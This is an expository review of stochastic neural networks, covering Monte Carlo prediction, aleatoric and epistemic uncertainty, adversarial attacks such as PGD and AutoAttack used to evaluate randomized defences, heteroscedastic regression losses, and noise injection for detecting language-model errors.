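# Noise as a model of uncertainty in neural networks, and whether stochastic layers improve robustness

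## Stochastic networks and the attacks used to test them

A stochastic neural network is one whose output depends partly on random numbers drawn afresh each time it runs, so it can give slightly different probabilities for the same photograph. Researchers build such networks for two reasons. One is to represent uncertainty about something unknown, such as the error of a sensor or the right value of a weight. The other is to defend against attacks. Image classifiers fail on pictures that someone has altered by an amount too small to notice, and many papers report that networks with built-in randomness fail less often. Whether those reports are reliable depends heavily on how the researchers computed the alterations.

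### Layers, and layers with noise in them

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights (the values that training adjusts), adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Its outputs are called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same picture always gets the same answer.

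The output of a stochastic layer depends on new random numbers at every run. A stochastic network has at least one such layer or has random weights. The designer can apply noise to the input, by adding a small random value to every pixel, or to the activations of a hidden layer. If the weights are random, each has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and every run uses one draw from it. A Bayesian neural network has random weights whose distribution is inferred from the training data.

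Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, cover all of these with one definition. A stochastic classifier is a function $f(x,\Theta)$ of an input $x$ and a random vector $\Theta$, and its prediction is the expected output over $\Theta$. Nobody can usually compute that expectation exactly, so in practice one runs the network $S$ times and takes the average:

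$$f^{S}(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x,\theta_s)$$

Each $\theta_s$ is a new draw. This is Monte Carlo prediction. If three passes over a photograph give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. The estimate is itself random, and with few passes a picture near the border between two classes can change its label from one run to the next. (Some versions of randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input, take a majority vote over the passes instead of an average.)

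Noise during training has a different effect from noise at prediction time. Dropout, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero while the network learns. Most users then switch it off, so the finished network is deterministic, although the noise has influenced its weights. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the noise on at prediction time and averages the outputs of several passes. The difference is important for security because noise that is off at prediction time cannot disrupt an attack. If a network trained with noise still resists attack after the noise is switched off, the protection comes from its weights.

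### Two sorts of uncertainty

What the noise stands for also varies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The next roll of a fair die is an example: a thousand recorded rolls leave it as open as before. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right model, which more data could reduce. Someone who has just moved house does not know how long the walk to the station takes, and a week of walking there mostly settles it. (Mostly, because the traffic lights remain.)

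In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) count uncertainty as epistemic when it comes from scarce data, a model too small for the task, or quirks of the training procedure. In a network with random weights, passes that each divide their probability between "cat" and "dog" point to aleatoric uncertainty, while passes that confidently predict different classes point to epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of these two parts. Noise is of interest as a defence partly because researchers hope that a manipulated picture, being unlike the training data, would make the passes disagree.

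### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier misclassifies it. For an input $x$ with true class $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ such that the classifier's answer on $x+\delta$ is not $y$.

Two limits on the size of an attacker's change are standard. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single number. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each of the picture's 3,072 values up or down by at most eight steps. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts). The usual cap on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under this limit, an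 attacker who changes only one value can move it by half its range. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 would give a length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public benchmark for defended models, uses these limits because changes this small should not alter the true label.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. This is infeasible to compute for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that for $\ell_p$ limits the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. In practice, then, robust accuracy is always relative to a stated attack and a stated limit, and it is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. A high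 figure may mean a strong network or a weak attack. Readers cannot tell which from the figure alone, and this problem is worse for random networks than for any others.

A threat model consists of this limit and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and whatever else is needed to compute gradients. If the network is stochastic, this attacker can also run private copies and sample their noise, but does not normally know the random draws that will decide the final prediction. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full class probabilities or just a label.

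### One step of PGD

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, PGD. Training a network means changing the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one step under the $\ell_\infty$ limit in this form:

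$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big)$$

The attack begins at a random point inside the permitted region $B$ around the original picture. The sign of the gradient $\nabla L$ shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker uses only this sign and moves each value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then returns any value that has passed the limit to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a limit of eight, a colour value that was 100 in the original can rise to at most 108. If its current value is 107, its gradient is positive and the step size is two, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. All 3,072 values move at once, and the attacker repeats the step tens or hundreds of times.

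PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a network is not robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one such failure to the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. When that probability is very close to one, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They found a network in which the gradient was rounded to zero for almost every colour value. Dividing all the network's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD's estimate of its robustness far more accurate. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong because its gradients do not guide the attack to the adversarial examples that exist.

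AutoAttack combines four attacks that have no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one network with vanishing gradients, the cross-entropy version of PGD left 79.67% of test pictures correctly classified, while the full bundle left 40.22%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

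### Why randomness needs a different attack

Everything above assumes that the attacker computes the gradient of the same network that makes the prediction. In a stochastic network, one backward pass gives the gradient for a single draw of the noise, but the next prediction will use another draw. Steps that follow single-draw gradients therefore partly cancel out. Attackers address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which draws the noise many times and attacks the average over those draws.

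There are two ways of averaging, and papers use both:

$$\nabla_x L\Big(\frac1S\sum_s f(x,\theta_s),\,y\Big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1S\sum_s \nabla_x L\big(f(x,\theta_s),\,y\big)$$

The left-hand expression is the gradient of the loss of the average prediction, and the right-hand expression is the average of the gradients of the losses of the individual predictions. Däubener and Fischer note that the two are equal when the loss is linear in the network's output but generally differ for cross-entropy.

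Suppose two draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the loss on their average, 0.5, weights the two draws equally, which is sensible because lowering either probability lowers the average by the same amount. Averaging the gradients instead weights each draw by the inverse of its probability, so the draw at 0.1 counts nine times as much as the draw at 0.9, and most of the step goes into a draw that already gives the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues therefore regard averaging the gradients as the weaker attack for convex losses, including cross-entropy. Croce and Hein use this method in AutoAttack's version for random models, averaging 20 gradients at each step. That version is still a serious test, and several randomized defences scored far below their published figures under it, but a defence that survives it has not necessarily been tested against the strongest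 EOT attack available.

Averaging over finitely many draws never removes the noise completely. The attacker computes the change to the input on one set of draws and the network classifies the result on another, so the attack direction is always a little off. Däubener and Fischer consider this mismatch a real source of robustness. How much robustness it provides against an attacker who can use many draws is a separate question.

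### The current yardstick

A claim about noise needs something to stand next to, and the obvious candidate is adversarial training. The idea is simple and expensive: during training, run PGD against the current weights, and train on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. After nearly a decade of proposed defences, Feng and colleagues write, only results obtained with adversarial training have stood the test of time at the customary limits. (Provable guarantees exist, but for much smaller changes.)

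The RobustBench leaderboard is the public record of such results. It scores models with AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes as the benchmark's standard tool. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly higher figure in a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but they measured it themselves and the leaderboard does not list it.

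| Model (CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 (the original PGD training) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% (73.10% under an adapted attack) |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% (self-reported) |

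Every defended model in the table uses adversarial training. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but its apparent gain disappears when the attack accounts for that operation. The best accuracy under attack is therefore about 74 or 75%, on small images and under one narrow limit on how much the attacker can change them.

This protection comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the 98 robust models on the same leaderboard track with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust ones were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate. Running PGD throughout training also takes a great deal of computing time. A defence that needed only some random numbers would be attractive even if it fell well short of 74%.

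Stochastic networks do not appear on the leaderboard because its rules require a fully deterministic forward pass. Croce and colleagues explain that EOT is often effective against random models but sometimes insufficient, and that robust accuracy changes meaning when a network can classify the same input correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Claims that noise improves robustness therefore rest on each paper's own evaluation, with its own attack and number of noise draws.

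Papers continue to make such claims. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026) reports significant gains in accuracy under PGD for an image classifier with noise correlated across the network. Croce and colleagues had already granted that randomization can improve robustness, but warned that it also adds variance to the attacker's gradient estimates, making standard attacks much less effective. This second effect raises measured accuracy without making the network more robust. Researchers dispute which effect produced a given gain, and whether to assume an attacker who has the weights and can average over thousands of draws or one who can only submit images and see the noisy outputs.

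## How a Gaussian noise assumption becomes predictive uncertainty

A network that estimates a number, such as the distance to an object in a photograph, usually trains on squared error: the gap between estimate and measurement, squared and averaged over the training data. The choice looks neutral, but it contains an assumption about noise. Suppose every measurement $y$ equals the network's output $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The negative logarithm of the probability density of one measurement is then

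$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\sigma^2+\frac12\log 2\pi$$

Maximum-likelihood training chooses the weights that make the observed data most probable, which means minimising the sum of these expressions. If $\sigma^2$ is the same constant for every input, the last two terms do not depend on the weights, and the first is squared error times a constant. Minimising squared error therefore amounts to fitting a Gaussian noise model of fixed width. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting, points out that absolute error similarly comes from a Laplace distribution of fixed width, which gives large errors more probability than a Gaussian does.

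On this reading, even an ordinary network has a predictive distribution, a bell curve centred on its output. But the curve has the same width for every input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, show why this is a problem with the example of estimating depth from a single picture. A richly textured scene with strong perspective lines should allow a confident estimate, but a picture of a blank wall should not.

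### Networks that predict their own error

The obvious remedy is a network that outputs a variance as well as a mean. Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, built one in the 1990s by adding a second output unit with an exponential function to keep it positive. The loss is the formula above, with both quantities now depending on the input:

$$L=\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\frac12\log\sigma^2(x)$$

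The network learns to predict the variance without being given correct values for it. If the predicted mean is off by 3, the loss is 4.5 with a predicted variance of 1, about 1.6 with a variance of 9, and about 2.35 with a variance of 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so over many similar inputs the predicted variance settles near their typical squared error.

Kendall and Gal applied this loss to every pixel of an image, with the logarithm of the variance as the output because that is numerically safer. They describe the result as learned attenuation: a pixel with high predicted variance contributes less to training, so wrong labels and hopeless cases do less damage. On Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes with laser-measured depths, the average relative error fell from 0.167 to 0.149. (The root-mean-square error, which large misses dominate, did not improve: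 3.92 before and 3.93 after.)

The same attenuation can prevent the network from learning parts of the data. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. If the mean is off by the same amount at two points, one with a predicted variance of 0.01 and the other with a variance of 1, this gradient is a hundred times larger at the first point. This is sensible if the second point really is noisy. But early in training, a large error may only mean that the network has not learned that region yet. The predicted variance then rises to match the error, which reduces the region's influence on the weights, and the error persists.

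Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, produced this failure on a problem that should be easy, a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the variance-predicting loss still hadn't fitted part of the wave after ten million, and it predicted a wide error band there. On a dataset of moving objects, the points that training had in effect treated as noise were those where objects interacted, which were the most important to predict.

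Nix and Weigend had already warned of this problem and proposed training in phases. They first fit the mean on half of the data with constant variance, then freeze the mean and fit the variance on the other half, and finally train both together. Seitzer and colleagues instead multiply each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, treated as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They found that $\beta=0.5$ was generally the best compromise.

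More recent work reports nearly the opposite problem. A large network can fit every training point exactly, noise included. As its training errors shrink to zero, the loss keeps falling if the predicted variance shrinks too. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that without held-out data for recalibration, the variance estimates collapsed to near zero and were useless on new inputs. They generally did not see the failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe, and many existing methods did well once the mean had converged and held-out data had been used to correct the variances. They propose training an ordinary network on the mean alone, then fitting a small variance predictor to its intermediate layers, using data the network was not trained on. This gave the best-scoring predictive distributions for most of the molecular properties they tested,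 although it did clearly worse than the $\beta$ method for one (polarisability).

Both failures occur because the variance output absorbs any error in the mean, whatever its cause. For example, Nix and Weigend trained a network on laser recordings whose only known noise came from rounding to the nearest whole number, an error of at most half a unit. The predicted error still ranged up to 6.92 units, and nearly all of that was the network's own misfit. The common name for the variance output, aleatoric uncertainty, is therefore accurate only if the mean is correct.

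### Following noise through the layers

So far we have assumed the noise is in the target. If it is in the input instead, as with a noisy camera, we can calculate its effect on the output layer by layer.

The output variance of a linear layer is easy to compute. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (variances on the diagonal, covariances off it), the output $w^\top x+b$ has variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. For example, with weights $w=(3,4)$ and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each input, the variance is $9\times0.25+16\times0.25=6.25$. The output's standard deviation is therefore 2.5, which is the standard deviation of the input noise, 0.5, times the length of the weight vector, 5. If the input is Gaussian, the output is exactly Gaussian.

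The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, breaks this. For a Gaussian input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of the output is

$$E[\max(0,X)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 0 and the spread of 2.5 from above, the average output is about 1.0, whereas a network without noise would output exactly 0. Noise therefore shifts the average activation as well as blurring it. The output is also no longer Gaussian, since half of its probability now sits at exactly zero.

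Jin, Dundar and Culurciello (2015), in *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise*, chained such formulas through whole image classifiers in the hope of resisting adversarial examples. Each activation becomes a mean and a variance, which are computed in one forward pass without random sampling, using about twice the usual memory. After each non-linear step they treat the result as Gaussian again, citing the central limit theorem, because the next layer typically adds up several hundred such values. They acknowledge that the approximation errors build up with depth. They also assume that the noise in different activations is independent, which cannot be quite right after the first layer, where neighbouring outputs share many of the same noisy inputs. At the final softmax they drop the variances, so the noise affects the answer only through shifts in the means, like the one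 from 0 to 1.0.

Dropping the variance at that last step throws away something useful. In a two-class problem the sigmoid function $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability, and because the function flattens out, a downward shift in a confident logit lowers the probability by more than an equal upward shift raises it. Noise in the logit therefore lowers the average probability. A standard approximation for a logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ is

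$$E[s(Z)]\approx s\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

A logit of exactly 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If the logit is instead Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 4, the approximation divides the mean by about 1.60, and the probability falls to about 0.78. This is close to the 0.775 given by numerical integration. The predicted class is the same in both cases, but the assumed noise lowers the model's confidence in it.

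With more than two classes, no exact formula is known for the average softmax output under Gaussian noise, so Kendall and Gal estimate it by sampling. Their network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit. They draw many samples of the logits from these Gaussians, apply the softmax to each and average the probabilities. Sampling adds little compute because the network calculates the means and variances only once.

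### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

Real errors often have heavy tails. A Gaussian puts 95.4% of its probability within two standard deviations of the mean, but on new stretches of the laser recording, Nix and Weigend found only 88.0% of the errors in that range. Errors outside it were therefore more than twice as common as a Gaussian predicts. With squared error, a few extreme points can also dominate the fit. Kendall and Gal ran their experiments with the Laplace version of the loss because it usually works better on images, and Jordahn and colleagues mention earlier work that used Student's t distribution, which also has heavy tails.

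A second failure arises when several answers are plausible. If drivers at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time, the best-fitting single Gaussian centres on driving straight ahead. Its large width does indicate uncertainty, but it gives the highest probability to a direction nobody takes. Nix and Weigend note that a mixture of Gaussians can handle such cases.

Correlated errors are easier to overlook. In the example with weights 3 and 4, independent noise gave a spread of 2.5. If one cause, such as a change in lighting, moves both inputs together, the spread is 3.5. If the two errors are always equal and opposite, it is 0.5. The noise on each input has the same size in all three cases, so a method that tracks only individual variances, as Jin and colleagues' does, cannot distinguish them. Keeping the full covariance matrix works for a handful of outputs, as Nix and Weigend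 suggest, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of values. For a layer with 100,000 activations, it would have ten billion entries.

### Noise in the weights as a set of possible models

A network with one fixed set of weights cannot represent uncertainty about those weights. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data (often a standard Gaussian), and updates it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction averages the network's outputs over the posterior. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior defines a model consistent with the data, and if these models give different predictions for an input, the data do not determine the answer.

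Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so practical methods choose a simpler family of distributions and search for its closest member. This is called variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout is the widely used version that needs the least computation. Kendall and Gal treat each random pattern of dropped activations as one draw from an approximate posterior. In their experiments, each convolutional layer drops activations with probability 0.2, and each prediction averages 50 passes. The main drawback is the time this averaging takes. They report that in the worst case, a network with dropout throughout, 50 passes often take 50 times as long as one.

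With several models in hand, one can separate the noise that each model predicts from the disagreement between models. For numerical outputs the tool is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{E_\theta\big[\sigma_\theta^2(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mu_\theta(x)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose three passes estimate a distance as 4, 5 and 6 metres, each with a predicted variance of 0.5. The average predicted variance is 0.5 and the variance of the three estimates is about 0.67, so the total variance is about 1.17.

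If the two terms are labeled correctly, more data should shrink the second and not change the first. Kendall and Gal tested this by training depth estimators on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D. They also ran the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes unlike the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
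| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

As predicted, the epistemic term falls by almost two thirds as the data quadruple and is higher on unfamiliar scenes, while the aleatoric term hardly changes. A parallel test on labelling the parts of street scenes gave the same results, with one exception. With four times as many street scenes, the epistemic term on indoor pictures rose slightly instead of falling, presumably because a network learns little about indoor scenes from photographs of roads.

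The two kinds of uncertainty are less separate in practice than the table suggests. Kendall and Gal modelled each kind alone and found that both gave nearly the same ranking of pixels from reliable to unreliable. They conclude that when one kind is left out of the model, the other partly compensates for it.

For classifiers, entropy takes the place of variance. It is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and for two classes it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a fair coin). Feng and colleagues write the split as

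$$H\big(E_\theta[p_\theta]\big)=E_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]+I(y;\theta)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is correct.

Two small cases show why the average alone is not enough. In the first, one sampled model gives the two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). In the second, both models give (0.5, 0.5). The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) either way, with a total entropy of 1 bit. But each model in the first case is fairly sure of itself, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. In the second case the models agree completely that the matter is a coin toss, and the model uncertainty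 is 0. (Attackers can push these quantities around too, as Feng and colleagues show for Bayesian networks.)

### Injected noise and inferred noise

This arithmetic works for any source of randomness. One can add noise of any size to any layer, run the network fifty times and call the variance of the outputs epistemic uncertainty, but whether that label is meaningful depends on where the noise came from.

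For small noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ on each input, a first-order expansion gives

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\varepsilon,\qquad \text{spread}\approx s\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$$

The spread is the chosen noise size times the local sensitivity, which is how steeply the output changes around this input. With weights (3, 4) the sensitivity is 5, so noise of 0.5 gives a spread of 2.5. Noise of 0.1 would give a spread of 0.5, and the prediction would look five times as certain without any new information. The spread of 2.5 describes the uncertainty a real sensor causes if 0.5 is that sensor's measured error, but it is a sensitivity in arbitrary units if someone picked 0.5 because it worked well. Jin and colleagues describe their noise as "unrelated to natural image statistics", and they tuned its size separately for each strength of attack.

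Unlike injected noise of a fixed size, inferred noise depends on the data. In a model with a single weight, estimated by averaging $n$ measurements that each have noise of standard deviation 1, a flat prior gives a posterior with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. That is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000. Injected noise of 0.1 would match the first figure only by coincidence and would be ten times too large for the second. In a model with many weights, the posterior is narrow in the directions that the data constrain well and wide in the others, so the data can make the same network sure about one input and unsure about another.

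The predictive spread still depends on sensitivity when the noise is inferred. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$ is the posterior covariance of the weights, the spread is approximately $\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,g}$, which again combines sensitivity with the size of a disturbance. *CUPID* (2026), which adds an uncertainty estimator to an already trained network, has a theorem of this form, in which the epistemic score is proportional to sensitivity times deviation, the distance between the network's internal features and a reconstruction of them. This deviation can differ between inputs. With noise of a fixed, hand-set size, the disturbance is the same for every input, so only the sensitivity varies.

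Monte Carlo dropout falls in between. Training fits the weights while the noise is on, but the designer sets the dropout rate. In a model with a single weight $w$ and a rate of 0.2, with the usual rescaling, each pass uses either 0 or $1.25w$. The standard deviation is half of $w$ however many measurements the model has seen, which is wrong if taken literally as a posterior. Yet the epistemic variance in Kendall and Gal's table does shrink with more data. A plausible explanation is that a deep network has enough spare weights for training to find settings where different dropout patterns give similar predictions, at least near the training data. Disagreement between the patterns is then informative about where the training data were, although its absolute size still depends on the chosen dropout rate.

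### Noise in language models

The distinction has become practical again because language models are too large for most Bayesian methods, while adding noise to one is easy. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to help detect when a model's answer is wrong. The usual approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers vary. Language models normally pick each next word at random according to their own probabilities, and Liu and colleagues count the resulting variation as mainly aleatoric. To add an epistemic part, they draw one vector of random values between 0 and 0.07 for each answer and add it to the activations in the upper third of the layers. The vector stays the same for the whole answer, so each answer comes from one slightly altered model.

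They drew ten answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set and used the entropy of the final answers to flag likely errors. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets wrong has higher entropy than one it gets right, where 50% is guessing. With noise, AUROC rose from 71.56% to 76.14% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 76.53% to 82.70% for Llama-3.2-3B, and accuracy did not fall. The gains were smaller on factual questions, with almost no gain for Phi-3 on TriviaQA (82.00% to 82.02%). Making word choice more random does not seem to be a substitute for noise, because detection without noise stopped improving as that randomness increased, and adding noise at that point still helped.

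The method works within limits, but it is less clear that it measures epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues present the noise as a stand-in for the posterior, arguing that a model trained on so much data should have a narrow one. That argument doesn't determine the width, and they chose it from six candidates by testing which detected errors best on validation data. In one model, the best width was 0.05 in the upper layers but 0.01 in the lower ones, because errors that enter early grow as they pass through later layers. Tuning the width this way reflects the network's sensitivity and takes no account of how much evidence the training data held on the question. Liu and colleagues themselves compare the purpose of sampling to "a kind of 'sensitivity analysis'", which seems the more accurate description.

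In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure sensitivity to noise without giving it a Bayesian interpretation. They add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the model) and record how much the log-probability of each generated word varies. In one logic puzzle about football positions, probability alone would have made a harmless word look more doubtful than an error. Llama began a sentence with "At", to which it had given a probability of only 0.252. Noise barely changed this, to 0.248, since several other openings would have worked equally well. Earlier in the same response, Llama had wrongly written that a player was now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.773. Noise lowered that to 0.696 and raised the probability of the correct word, "right", from 0.222 to 0.295.

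Wen and colleagues compared this score with TokUR, a method that disturbs the weights to imitate a Bayesian network, on 300 responses containing mistakes. Noise on the embeddings was better at locating the wrong steps in all twelve combinations of task, model and cutoff, although several of the gaps are within the margin of error. They also tried replacing the random noise with a single small step in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response, and this did as well or better every time. A deliberately chosen worst-case step should be a poor replacement for noise that works by sampling plausible models, so the result fits better with the idea that both methods measure how easily a small disturbance changes the answer.

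*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that a small disturbance of the embeddings is locally equivalent to a small disturbance of the weights. Its evidence is that Gaussian noise on the embeddings detects errors about as well as dropout at prediction time. Similar scores on one task do not prove an equivalence. But if the claim is right, it is evidence against the Bayesian reading of both methods, because applying dropout to a trained model at a hand-picked rate would then be another way of measuring sensitivity.

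## The case for learned noise in hidden layers

If a hidden layer is noisy during training, the network has to learn weights that give correct answers despite the noise, which should also make it harder to push into the wrong class. The last layer classifies a picture from its features, the activations that layer receives. Without noise, the features are a single point, and the answer is correct if that point lies anywhere on the right side of the boundary between two classes. Noise spreads the point into a cloud, and the whole cloud has to fit on the right side. Training therefore moves the boundary away from the data, so an attacker who can shift the features only a little no longer reaches it. If this works, it improves robustness without adversarial examples during training and with almost no extra computation.

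### Why noise should widen margins

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, work the argument out for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Their network adds Gaussian noise $z$ to the features $f(x)$ just before a linear last layer:

$$h(x)=w^\top\big(f(x)+z\big)+b,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

Let $m=y\,(w^\top f(x)+b)$ be the margin without noise, which is positive when the answer is correct. The noise reaches the output with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, so the noisy margin is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. The chance of a correct answer is the chance that this quantity is above zero:

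$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

Without noise, margins of 0.1 and 10 both always give a correct answer. With $s=1$, a margin of 0.1 gives a correct answer only 54% of the time, a margin of 1 gives 84%, and a margin of 3 gives 99.9%. The training loss also favors larger margins. At a margin of 2, the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 without noise, but with $s=2$ it averages about 0.36 because roughly one draw in six gives a wrong answer. Doubling the margin to 4 lowers the average to about 0.09.

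If an attack can lower the margin by at most $\Delta$, it can reduce the chance of a correct answer to $\Phi((m-\Delta)/s)$. With $m=3$, $\Delta=1$ and $s=1$, the chance falls only from 99.9% to 97.7%. But if $\Delta$ is larger than $m$, the chance falls below one half for any amount of noise. Noise at prediction time therefore cannot, on its own, make the network usually right on a two-class example that the attack has pushed across the boundary. It can only make the wrong answer less certain. With ten classes this holds only approximately. If a network is right most of the time under a competent attack, the main reason must be its margins.

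Training can also raise $m/s$ in ways that don't help, by scaling up the features or, if the noise is learned, by shrinking it. Suppose $m=2$, $\Delta=3$ and $s=1$, so that the attack succeeds. If training raises the margin to 6 and $\Delta$ stays at 3, accuracy under attack is 99.9%. If training instead triples all the features, the margin is also 6, but $\Delta$ becomes 9 and accuracy under attack is 0.1%. The two networks are equally accurate on unaltered pictures.

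### Noise set by hand

The simplest way to keep training from shrinking the noise is to fix its variance. Jin and colleagues, whose layer-by-layer calculation needs no random draws, gave every pixel noise of the same fixed variance. They tested the method with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign where PGD takes many small ones. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of half a colour step, accuracy under attack rose from 72.3% to 78.1%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 24.8% to 33.4%. The limit was a sixteenth of today's usual 8/255, and they matched the noise level to the strength of each attack, which a defender could not do in practice. When they applied the method to an adversarially trained network, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.8 points (82.1% to 82.9%).

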